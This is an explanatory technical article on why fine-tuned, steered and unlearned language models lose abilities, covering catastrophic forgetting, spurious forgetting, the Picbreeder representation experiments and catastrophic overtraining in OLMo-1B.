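# Why fine-tuned, steered and unlearned language models lose behaviour when conditions shift

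## Training, later changes, and what it means to lose a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers usually change a model after its first round of training. They train it further on instructions or company documents, alter its internal signals while it runs, or try to delete something it has learned. These changes often damage abilities the model already had. They can also wear off, or fail to appear when the model is given unfamiliar input. The best-known example is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it is trained on something new.

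### From pretraining to a finished model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts. They stay fixed while people use the model. Its activations are the numbers the network computes from the weights and a particular input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. Training measures the model's error with a loss, which for a language model is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. At each training step, an algorithm calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and the learning rate sets how far the weights move.

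In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text from a very large general collection. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but tends to continue a text when a user wants an answer. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. It commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more probable. SFT comes first because without it, as Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) explain in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, a model may get too little usable signal from reinforcement learning or may produce unreadable reasoning. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and most of the evidence about forgetting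 comes from comparing them.

Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about one billion parameters (weights) each at a range of learning rates. Models trained at higher learning rates lost more of their general ability, even when compared at points where they fitted the fine-tuning data equally well. The same work also addresses catastrophic overtraining, the finding that pretraining beyond some point improves the base model but worsens the model produced by later changes.

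### Three later changes

Fine-tuning acts on the weights. Once it is done, the old model exists only as an earlier checkpoint, if somebody kept one.

Steering changes a model's internal activations while it runs. Engineers add a direction, called the steering vector, to the activations or remove one from them. They often compute this vector from the difference between the model's activations on contrasting prompts. The weights do not change, so switching the vector off restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to changing the starting point on it, and steering to deflecting the path across it.

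Unlearning is training or editing meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model and keep the rest, usually by changing the weights. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) describes the ideal as a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data in question. The only sure way to get there is to retrain from scratch without those data, which takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers use approximations. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) argues for keeping the word for this strict goal, because many benchmarks give a model credit for not disclosing something on the test prompts, which it can do while the data still influence it.

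### Forgetting, from small networks to language models

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. They taught a small network to add one to other digits and then to add two, and a single round of training on the twos disrupted what it had learned about the ones. The subject got little attention in the early years of deep learning until Srivastava and colleagues revived interest in 2013 with a test on a single pair of tasks. Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, then trained networks on three pairs of tasks, one task after the other. They found that dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave the best balance of old and new learning. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, traced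 the loss to weights that matter for an old task but change during training on a new one. Their remedy penalises movement in each weight according to its importance for the old task. With it, one network learned several Atari games in sequence, while ordinary training never got past one. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, examined the internals of image networks and found that the amount of forgetting depends on how similar the two tasks are. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, trained generative language models of one to seven billion parameters on five instruction tasks in a row. The largest BLOOMZ model fell from 49% to 33% on reading comprehension and from 33% to 26% on a broad exam of domain knowledge, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. Commercial-style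 training seems to do less harm. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, examined almost thirty widely used combinations of model and training method and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with the worst of it in questions about culture and general knowledge.

### Two kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a behaviour was trained or tested and the data the model receives later. The term covers two different events.

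Training a model again can make it worse at something it could already do. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on its contracts, which changes its weights, and then find that the model gets sums wrong that it used to get right.

At other times the weights stay the same but the inputs change. Say a shop uses a model to sort complaints and tests it on emails in English. Then customers start leaving voice messages, and the transcripts are full of slang. The model sorts these badly, though it still handles the emails as well as before.

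Researchers use "out of distribution" in two senses. Rofin and colleagues apply it to every task unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so a drop there means damage to the model's older abilities. They note that other researchers apply it to inputs that resemble the training data but differ in some property. A reader who sees that "out-of-distribution performance fell" has to check which of these was measured. New inputs are the main problem for steering vectors, while unlearning has to withstand both new inputs and new training.

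### What a benchmark score leaves out

A fixed benchmark tests one checkpoint on one set of questions. If the shop measures accuracy only on emails, it learns little about accuracy on transcripts, unless it has reason to think that emails and transcripts are alike.

The law firm's case is less obvious because even a strong base model can lose abilities during fine-tuning. Its score measures performance at its current weights, and fine-tuning changes them. Two models with equal scores can differ a lot in how quickly their performance falls as their weights change. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models with a method designed to make them less sensitive to such changes. These models had similar or slightly worse loss than models trained with the standard recipe, but kept more of their abilities after fine-tuning,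 so choosing by base-model score would have favoured the models that lost more.

Even a comparison of scores before and after a change can mislead, because gains cancel losses. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly both times may have lost fifteen answers and gained fifteen others. Harmon and colleagues therefore follow each question separately and sort it into one of four outcomes: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. They also correct for luck. With k answer options, they estimate the share of right-then-wrong flips that guessing alone would produce as

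(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after).

If two models guess at random on yes-or-no questions, the second will seem to have "forgotten" a quarter of the test (0.5 × 0.5), and the correction reduces this to zero. The correction assumes that a model without the answer guesses evenly among the options, and that its guesses before and after are independent. Real models may not meet these assumptions. A bigger limitation, which Harmon and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model that starts getting a question wrong may still have the answer and only fail to produce it.

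### Three meanings of loss

A behaviour may be missing for any of three reasons. Training may have overwritten the mechanism in the weights that produced it. That mechanism may still exist but no longer affect the model's output. Or the behaviour may never have extended to the inputs on which it now fails.

Goodfellow and colleagues illustrate the first two meanings with a network that understands Spanish and is then trained on Italian. Units that handled verb conjugation may end up handling plurals, in which case the old ability is gone. Or the network may keep its representation of the second person of "to be" and lose only the link to it from the Spanish word "eres". The third meaning would apply if the Spanish network were given a page of Portuguese, which it would handle poorly without having lost any ability.

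Two checks help separate the three cases. One is to run the same inputs through a checkpoint from before the supposed loss, and the other is to retrain the model briefly and measure how fast the behaviour returns.

| What happened | Earlier checkpoint, same inputs | Brief retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overwritten | Behaviour present | Returns about as slowly as a model without it would learn it |
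| Unused | Behaviour present | Returns fast, even for items absent from the retraining data |
| Never covered | Behaviour absent | Nothing to restore; the model has to learn it for these inputs |

If a model is tested on the same items it was retrained on, the retraining might have taught it the answers again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. Then they trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the original people dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each checkpoint they retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. After this retraining, the checkpoint at the point of collapse scored close to 100%, and the one at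 the end of the new task scored 96%, so the model had kept almost all of that knowledge without using it. The 10% figure counts only the first token of each answer, while the recovered scores require the whole answer, so the comparison if anything understates the recovery.

Researchers apply the same logic to unlearning. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) retrains models on text that covers the erased topic but leaves out the answers to the test questions. If a model can then answer those questions again, this suggests the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. Knowledge can even come back after fine-tuning on harmless data that does not contain it, an effect researchers call benign relearning.

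A model can fail to recall facts through a whole training run even though most of them are still stored in its weights and have not been overwritten. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on facts about invented people. Its recall of older facts collapsed, then recovered as training continued, although none of the old facts reappeared in the data. Only later did recall slowly decline again. When the new facts concerned real products, recall never recovered during training, but most of the old facts returned when the researchers subtracted a single direction from the change in each weight matrix. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect.

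If fine-tuning goes on long enough, it can overwrite a behaviour that at first only went unused. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a small network on an artificial grammar in which every symbol could expand in six ways, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of them. The network soon stopped producing the other three, but it still interpreted them correctly in its input for orders of magnitude more steps before that ability faded too. The time until the output changes is inversely proportional to the learning rate, whereas the time until the internal representation decays is inversely proportional to its square. The first relation is expected if the weights move steadily in one direction, and the second if random jitter accumulates. The researchers saw something similar in a model trained on English and French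 and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French long before step 100. Until about step 100, French came back at once when they returned it to the data, but after that the model relearned it much less readily.

In the retraining test, fast relearning is good evidence that the machinery survived, but the grammar experiment also shows that slow relearning is much weaker evidence that it did not. Luo, Lee and colleagues compared relearning with learning from scratch, on one random seed. The grammar has four levels of rules. Between the fast loss and the slow one, the network relearned the dropped rules at the upper three levels faster than a fresh network could learn them. From the last checkpoint, only the top level kept that advantage. These results match the table's predictions. But relearning was already slowing down while the internal representations were still intact, because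 continued fine-tuning kept lowering the probabilities of the dropped rules, and retraining had to undo that first. From every checkpoint, the simplest rules, at the bottom level, took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch.

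## Same output, different internal structure: the Picbreeder experiment

Retraining a model to see how fast a behaviour returns only indirectly shows what its weights still contain. Looking inside would be more direct, but nobody can check what every neuron of a large language model does on every possible input. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check this way, each of which draws a single picture. They compared pairs of networks that draw the same picture: one that people had bred over many generations, and one that the researchers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing a loss step by step. The two networks in each pair computed the picture in different ways and reacted very differently to small changes in their weights.

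This result led the researchers to propose the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, that training towards a fixed objective tends to give a network a disorderly internal structure. Good scores hide this disorder, which makes it harder for the network to generalise or learn something new.

### How people bred the pictures

Picbreeder was a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. It showed users fifteen pictures and let them pick one or more as parents. The software made random changes to the networks that generated those pictures, and the user chose again from the offspring. Users could publish their results for others to continue breeding. There was no set target, so someone breeding an egg could switch to breeding a teapot if the picture began to look like one. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 9,758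 published pictures with their ancestry. Kumar and colleagues examined three Picbreeder pictures: a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

A network generates each picture by computing the colour of every pixel from its position. The inputs are the pixel's x and y coordinates, its distance from the centre and a constant, and the outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Each neuron applies one of several functions, such as a sine, which makes patterns repeat, or a bell curve. A bell-curve neuron that computes 2e^(−x²) − 1 has the same value at x and −x, so later neurons that use its output can have the same left-right symmetry. The breeding software, NEAT, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds a neuron or a connection.

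Pixel positions are the only inputs, so the picture is a complete record of what the network does. Each neuron's activation at every pixel likewise makes a picture of everything that neuron does, so a researcher can follow the skull as it takes shape layer by layer.

### The same pictures by gradient descent

The bred networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip layers. When Kumar and colleagues gave the skull's wiring new random weights and trained it by gradient descent, all three attempts got stuck. They therefore rewrote each bred network as an ordinary layered one that computes exactly the same thing, adding neurons that only pass a value on to the next layer. They gave this layered design random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colours of all 65,536 pixels. The trained networks produce images that look identical to the originals.

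The rewriting also makes the comparison fairer. The bred weights fit the layered design, so the design allows an orderly solution, but gradient descent found a different one.

### What the neurons and the weights showed

In the bred skull, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists to the end. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns, and the remaining neurons repeat them. The gradient-trained skull has far more. Its twelve hidden layers contain fine, irregular patterns that mostly look nothing like a skull, and the two sides match only in the final output.

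The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the bred skull, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the bred apple, one weight swings the stem from side to side. Changing a weight in the gradient-trained skull smears the picture and nearly always breaks its symmetry. The published examples are a selection that the researchers say shows both kinds of network at their best. They also released every sweep, but did not count how many weights had each kind of effect.

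These pictures illustrate the hypothesis's terms. A representation is *fractured* when a network encodes one regularity several times in disconnected parts. The gradient-trained butterfly network encodes the left and right wings separately, although they are mirror images. In a *unified* representation, the network encodes the regularity once and reuses it, as the bred butterfly network does with the symmetry. A representation is *entangled* when features that should vary independently share parts of the network. In the gradient-trained apple network, weights that change the size of the fruit also change the stem, and the stem's colour shifts with the background. The bred apple network has a *factored* representation, which builds the background, body and stem separately and then combines them.

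Kumar and colleagues tested whether the gradient-trained network is just as orderly as the bred one but spreads each feature over many neurons, so that no single neuron looks tidy. They first recombined the neurons of each layer along the directions in which their activations vary most, which made the patterns only slightly more regular. Then they changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that does not depend on how the features line up with individual neurons. The bred skull still changed coherently, while the trained one still fell apart. Networks with ReLU, a more conventional neuron function, were also disorderly, though there are no bred ReLU networks to compare them with.

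### From a skull to a general claim

The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them gets thinner along the way.

1. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still compute it differently. The experiment shows this.
2. Such networks can react differently when somebody changes their weights. The experiment shows this too, for changes to single weights and for changes in random directions.
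3. A fractured, entangled network will therefore learn new things less well. This is an inference.
4. Ordinary training tends to produce such networks. Three pictures support this.
5. Large language models have the same defect. This is conjecture.

The first two steps resemble the familiar point that different causal systems can produce identical observations but respond differently to interventions. Thomas (2025) argues in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I* that no amount of passive observation can show which system one has. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) applies this distinction between observation and intervention to the fractured entangled hypothesis. Benchmarking a model only observes it, whereas fine-tuning and unlearning intervene on it.

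The third step matters most for forgetting. Kumar and colleagues reason that learning moves a network through neighbouring settings of its weights, so it should go better if most of those settings preserve what the network already does. Training on one task would disturb another if their machinery is entangled. Fractured machinery would prevent an improvement in one context from carrying over to others, so a model with separate arithmetic for calculus and for physics could get better at one and not the other.

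But the researchers did not train either skull network any further. Fine-tuning moves many weights at once, in directions that reduce the loss, and a network whose output is badly damaged by arbitrary weight changes may still work well after changes chosen by training. A direct test would train both networks to close one of the skull's eyes, then compare how long each took and how much the training damaged the rest of the picture. In language models, the closest thing to a controlled test of entanglement comes from unlearning.

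### Why breeding might favour networks that vary well

Biologists call a lineage's capacity to produce useful variants "evolvability". Picbreeder's users never had to look at the wiring, so they did not select directly for orderly networks. But a picture has descendants only if somebody likes its mutants. A random change that opens the skull's mouth gives the user something to choose, but if nearly every change produces a smear, the lineage probably ends. Over many generations, this should favour networks whose random changes produce coherent pictures.

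The order of discovery may also matter. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, and a face with eyes and a mouth appeared before anything that looked like a skull. Later networks inherited both. Kumar and colleagues compare this to two-sided symmetry in flatworms, which later animals built on. The gradient-trained network was trained directly on the finished skull and acquired no symmetry to build on.

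Ordinary gradient descent lacks this selection among descendants. The loss depends on the output at the current weights and does not directly reward a network for having nearby weights that also produce good outputs, although training can indirectly favour low sharpness.

The comparison with natural evolution is also loose, because Picbreeder's selectors were people, who like symmetry and recognise faces. Their choices added information that the pixel colours of one skull do not contain. They also make the test a little circular, because people bred networks whose variants looked meaningful to them, and Kumar and colleagues then judged the networks by the same standard. This circularity does not explain why the gradient-trained skull loses its shape so easily, but it means the bred skull's advantage could be smaller for changes that no user was selecting for.

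### Separating the causes

The Picbreeder networks differ from those trained by gradient descent in more than the training algorithm. They started small and grew, people selected among them with no target image, and they learned things in a different order. Any of these differences could be responsible for the difference in internal structure, and Kumar and colleagues do not blame gradient descent itself. They cite *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (Woolley and Stanley, 2011), which used NEAT to evolve networks towards fixed Picbreeder images without human selection. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target contributes to fracture, though size is only a rough sign of it.

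Earle and colleagues, including Kumar, kept the open-ended search but replaced the people with AI models that can interpret images. These agents tended to return to the same kinds of picture, but they did evolve a skull. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part, reports in its summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, that this skull changes more smoothly than the gradient-trained one but less cleanly than the one people bred. This fits the idea that open-ended selection helps, but the comparison covers only one skull evolved by the agents.

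A network's wiring also affects its internal structure. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, a separate group (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) kept the bred network's pattern of connections in the layered design, gave the other weights new random values and trained the network by gradient descent. The result was partly orderly, with many symmetric neurons. They also pruned trained networks by repeatedly finding pairs of neurons with nearly the same pattern, deleting one of each pair and retraining the rest. In one case, this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343. The remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetric.

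To measure this, they nudged each remaining weight in turn and asked an AI model whether the picture still showed its subject, such as a skull. The score is the share of weights for which it did. With the same number of weights left, three standard pruning methods scored zero on all three pictures, while the new method scored above zero on each. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular number of layers. The score measures something narrower than the original sweeps did, because it doesn't distinguish a weight that has no effect from one that makes the skull wink.

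Do and colleagues also trained small networks to combine stripe patterns and found that the orderly solutions had lower sharpness than the disorderly ones, which is a useful link to other explanations of forgetting. Their theory is less convincing. It predicts that nearly every low-loss solution at the best width and depth is orderly, but in their own table the share is 0.26% for a task with three stripe patterns.

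The most direct evidence that gradient descent can do better comes from Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, two of whom worked on the original paper. They repeated the butterfly comparison and got the same disorder from ordinary training. Then they added a second network that compresses each neuron's pattern to two numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The drawing network minimises

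task loss + λ × reconstruction error,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. An irregular pattern is hard to rebuild from two numbers, so the penalty pushes neurons towards regular ones. With this change, or with a variant that compresses a whole layer's response to each pixel, gradient descent produced butterflies with visibly more symmetric neurons. It did not do so from every random start, and the successful networks drew the small body of the butterfly slightly less well.

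The penalty is designed to make neurons more regular, so more regular neurons do not by themselves show that the network is better. Sheppard and colleagues therefore also trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on division modulo 97. Such a network usually memorises its training examples long before it can solve new problems. With a standard penalty on large weights, it typically needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems, and the best version of the added penalty cut this to 8,000. So regular structure can come with faster generalisation. The researchers also expect benefits for continual learning, but they did not test for forgetting in these experiments.

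### Would more data fix it?

These networks are tiny and each learns a single picture, so the results may not apply to language models. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture stands for everything a network does, because each pixel is a separate input with its own correct answer. This only partly answers the objection, because a language model meets the same regularity in many settings, and training might favour one mechanism that covers them all. The researchers raise this possibility themselves and ask what would happen if a network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions.

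Do and colleagues trained one network on three target pictures and found that its neurons became harder to interpret. But the pictures were unrelated, so there was little to gain from reusing the same internal components across them. Training on a thousand different skulls would be a better test of whether varied targets produce a unified internal structure.

For language models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence is mostly uneven behaviour. They asked GPT-3 to add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, and it was right three times out of three. When they asked about three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it was wrong all three times. They infer that it used different machinery for the two sums, but it could also have had one adding mechanism that the animal question failed to trigger. GPT-4 gets such sums right, which the researchers say could mean either that the machinery became unified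 or that more data covered the gaps. Their earlier argument, that the same output can come from different internal structures, implies that outputs alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

Evidence from inside models is more relevant, but it is mixed. Kumar and colleagues cite work on a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, which tracks the board using many narrow rules. Sheppard and colleagues point to orderly structures that others have found inside language models for counting, colours and days of the week. They also cite Nick Cammarata's contrary view that neural networks are easier to understand than researchers had thought. Yet GPT-5's score on following instructions fell by 18.3% when other researchers reworded prompts without changing their meaning.

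Sheppard and colleagues suggest that the amount of data may explain the mixture, because representations become more unified for well-covered topics but stay fractured for sparsely covered ones. If so, fine-tuning should first damage abilities learned from little data. The large losses that Harmon and colleagues found in questions about culture and general knowledge would fit this explanation, but rare facts could also be fragile because the model was trained on recalling them only a few times.

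## OLMo-1B: more pretraining, worse results after fine-tuning

The two skull networks produced the same image but reacted differently to changes in their weights. A single language model can also become more sensitive to such changes during pretraining, so that a change of a given size does more and more damage even as the model's scores keep improving. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this progressive sensitivity in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They found that the damage can grow to exceed the improvement, which is how they explain catastrophic overtraining.

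A common estimate puts the best amount of pretraining text for a fixed computing budget at about 20 tokens per parameter. Developers have good reasons to train small models on more, because small models take little compute to run and their base scores keep rising well past that point. Meta trained Llama 2 7B on about 13 times the estimated amount and Llama 3 8B on more than 90 times. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo-1B, an open model with about one billion parameters, on about 150 times the estimated amount.

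### The public checkpoints

The institute published checkpoints from throughout OLMo-1B's pretraining. Springer and colleagues took six of them, spanning 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, and fine-tuned each in three ways. For two of these, they trained the model to follow instructions, using either Anthropic-HH (180,000 instructions with preferred responses) or 200,000 random examples from the TULU collection. The third method, LLaVA, connects a language model to an image-processing network and trains the combination to answer questions about pictures.

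For each checkpoint and instruction dataset, they tried seven learning rates and kept the one that worked best on the fine-tuning task. Otherwise, a late checkpoint might score worse only because the learning rate suited an early one better.

The researchers measured instruction following with AlpacaEval, in which a judge model picks the better of two answers. One answer usually comes from GPT-4, which beats a one-billion-parameter model so often that differences between checkpoints are hard to see. The researchers therefore replaced GPT-4 with a weaker model that had the same architecture as the checkpoints and was fine-tuned on the same data, and used Llama 3 70B as the judge. The scores show which checkpoints do better, but they are not comparable across models or datasets.

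With more pretraining, the base model improved on every benchmark. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, however, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It was also about 2% worse on ARC, a set of school science questions, with similar drops on tests of physical common sense and sentence completion. Overall, it performed at the level of a model pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

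The image training gave more mixed results. With longer pretraining, scores on picture questions kept rising, but the physical common-sense score fell. On several other text benchmarks, the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one widened. A wider gap means fine-tuning lowers the score more, but the final model gets worse only if that extra loss exceeds the gain from longer pretraining.

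### Noise of a fixed size

All the public checkpoints come from one training run in which the learning rate gradually fell. A later checkpoint has therefore seen more text and also stopped at a lower learning rate, and either could explain its fragility. To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters (not counting those that encode the vocabulary). They used six amounts of web text, from 4 to 128 billion tokens, with a separate run for each amount in which the learning rate fell to zero. At 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-parameter model had seen more than 4,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B.

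Before fine-tuning these models, they tried a cruder change and added random noise to the weights:

new weights = old weights + ε, where ε ~ N(0, γ²Σ).

Here N is the normal distribution and Σ describes the spread of the random weights at the start of training, so the noise in each layer is proportional to the typical size of that layer's starting weights. Springer and colleagues used values of γ from 0.0025 to 0.04. At 0.04, a weight typically moves by 4% of the typical starting size in its layer. The starting weights do not depend on how long pretraining lasts, so for a given γ every model gets noise of the same size.

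They then measured perplexity on web text outside the models' training data. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 20 tokens, so lower is better.

At every noise level, the rise in perplexity grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. That is progressive sensitivity in its simplest form. The perplexity of the noisy model, on the other hand, first fell and then rose, tracing a U. It is the sum of two quantities:

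perplexity after noise = base perplexity + damage from noise.

Early in pretraining, the base model improves quickly and the damage is small. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that going from 8 to 16 billion tokens lowers the base perplexity by 3 and raises the damage by 1. The noisy model's perplexity then falls by 2. Later, the base model improves more slowly and the damage grows faster. If going from 64 to 128 billion tokens lowers the base perplexity by only 0.5 and raises the damage by 2, the noisy model's perplexity rises by 1.5. The turning point comes where the two rates are equal. Springer and colleagues call it the inflection point, although it is the bottom of the U, not a mathematical inflection.

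With more noise, the turning point comes earlier in pretraining. Pretraining improves the base model by the same amount regardless of the noise added afterwards, but more noise does more damage, and that damage grows faster as pretraining continues, so it catches up with the improvement after fewer tokens. With very little noise, the turning point may come after more pretraining than anyone has tried.

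### Fixed and tuned learning rates

Random noise might be a poor guide to fine-tuning, so Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned their small models on ten datasets, for tasks such as judging sentiment, answering questions, solving maths problems and writing Python code. At first they used the same learning rate for every model, which they treated as the counterpart of adding noise of a fixed size. They don't formally justify this, but they found that the distance the weights moved was roughly proportional to the learning rate and nearly independent of the amount of pretraining.

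As with noise, fine-tuning at a given learning rate raised web-text perplexity more the longer a model had been pretrained. At high enough learning rates, the final perplexity fell and then rose as pretraining increased, and the rise began earlier at higher rates. Sometimes even perplexity on the fine-tuning task itself got worse beyond a certain amount of pretraining.

In practice, developers choose a learning rate for each model. If a heavily pretrained model can learn the new task with smaller steps, the smaller change may make up for the greater sensitivity. The result then depends on how the best learning rate for the task changes as pretraining gets longer:

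- If it falls quickly, both the new task and the old abilities keep improving.
- If it falls slowly, the new task may improve while the old abilities decline.
- If it stays constant, both eventually decline.

The main results with tuned learning rates cover the 30-million-parameter models on six tasks. Web-text perplexity eventually rose for four of them: maths, Python, film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Performance on the task itself declined for the sentence-judging task and for sorting questions by type. Neither measure worsened for a set of questions about social situations.

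So tuning the learning rate only sometimes prevents overtraining. A developer who cares more about preserving old abilities can choose a lower rate than the task calls for. This may delay the turning point, but the model then learns the task less well.

### Why features learned late add fragility

Springer and colleagues also proved that the same behaviour occurs in a very simple network, where it is possible to see what causes the fragility. The network multiplies its input by one matrix and then another, with nothing in between, and pretraining teaches it to reproduce a fixed target matrix. The target splits into independent parts, called features, which each map one input direction to one output direction. A feature's strength, σ, is its singular value. Earlier work had shown that a network of this kind, starting from very small weights, learns the features one after another, strongest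 first, so it learns more of them when pretraining is longer.

The loss is the sum of the squared errors, so learning a feature of strength σ removes an error of σ². But it also exposes the network to noise. The network stores the feature as √σ in each of its two matrices, and noise in one matrix gets multiplied by the √σ in the other. If the matrices have d rows and columns and the noise in each entry has variance γ², this adds an expected error of dγ²σ for each matrix, or 2dγ²σ in total. A feature that the network has not learned has a value of zero in both matrices and adds nothing. Learning one more feature therefore changes the loss after noise by

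2dγ²σ − σ² = σ(2dγ² − σ).

The feature helps if σ is greater than 2dγ² and hurts if σ is smaller. The table shows the results for d = 100 and four invented strengths.

| Strength of feature | Error removed by learning it | Error added by noise, γ = 0.05 | Error added by noise, γ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

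With the weaker noise, learning each of the first three features improves the noisy network, but learning the fourth makes it worse. Doubling γ quadruples the harm from each feature, so the third also does more harm than good. A feature's benefit is proportional to the square of its strength, while its harm is proportional to the strength itself, so the harm exceeds the benefit when a feature is weak enough. The network learns weaker features later, so every feature after the first harmful one also makes the noisy network worse.

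For fine-tuning, the theory assumes a new task with the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature from its old strength to the new one. Features at zero stay at zero, because the update to each matrix is proportional to the corresponding entry in the other. Each learned feature then adds an error on the original task of

(new strength − old strength)².

The damage from each feature is never negative, so the total can only grow as pretraining adds features. That proves progressive sensitivity for this network. For catastrophic overtraining, the damage from a feature must also exceed its old strength squared, which is what the network gained by learning it. This happens only if fine-tuning more than doubles the feature's strength, though the formal proof requires a factor of four to leave room for approximation errors. A task that only weakens a feature, or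 switches it off, can at worst cancel the gain. When Springer and colleagues call overtraining "inevitable" without regularization, they are referring to tasks that strengthen the late features enough.

Regularization here is a penalty, with weight λ, on moving away from the pretrained network. With the penalty, each feature settles at

(new strength + λ × old strength) / (1 + λ).

If λ = 1, the feature moves only halfway to its value for the new task. This cuts the damage to the original task to a quarter, but a quarter of the feature's initial error on the new task remains. Fine-tuning also has to more than triple a feature's strength before longer pretraining hurts. A larger λ delays that point further and leaves more of the new task unlearned.

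The theory explains the loss of old abilities, but not why late OLMo-1B checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval, which tests what fine-tuning was teaching them. In the linear network without a penalty, longer pretraining always helps the new task, because it gives fine-tuning more features to adjust.

### A habit that fine-tuning leaves in place

OLMo-1B lost useful abilities, but a model can also keep a habit that its developer wants to remove. The researchers illustrate this with a student who fine-tunes Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, on 2,000 maths word problems, each paired with a short Python program that solves it. The fine-tuned model writes correct programs, but each starts with a docstring, a block of explanatory text, that just repeats the question. To save tokens, the student deletes the docstrings from the training data and fine-tunes the model again, choosing the learning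 rate in the standard way, by the lowest loss on held-out examples, but the new model still writes docstrings.

Gemma-2B had probably seen many such programs in its earlier training. Some fine-tuning settings remove the docstrings, but not the ones with the lowest held-out loss. One likely reason is that the loss averages over every token of a program, while whether the model writes a docstring depends mostly on the token that opens it. A model can predict the rest of the program very well and still get that token wrong.

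Both failures occurred with ordinary fine-tuning recipes, and the researchers use them to argue that developers should aim for adaptability, meaning that a model learns new tasks easily and keeps its old abilities. However, the Gemma example is weak evidence about overtraining. It covers one finished model, with no comparison to earlier checkpoints, so it does not show that long pretraining made the habit harder to change. Progressive sensitivity might even suggest the opposite, since a model that reacts strongly to small weight changes would seem easier to change.

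### Larger models and other groups

Springer and colleagues found no overtraining in OLMo-7B at up to 3 trillion tokens. This is weak evidence about larger models in general, because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter, and OLMo-1B started to decline at around 2,500. If that ratio determines when decline starts, OLMo-7B would start to decline at about 17 trillion tokens, not far above the 15 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3 8B. But nobody has established that it does, and larger models may be more robust.

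The differences in OLMo-1B are also small and come from a single pretraining run, so a drop of 2% or 3% could by itself be a peculiarity of that run. The experiments with small models make this less likely, since the same trend appeared across sizes, datasets and kinds of change. Springer and colleagues conjecture that progressive sensitivity is universal, although they did not test reinforcement learning or pruning (deleting weights).

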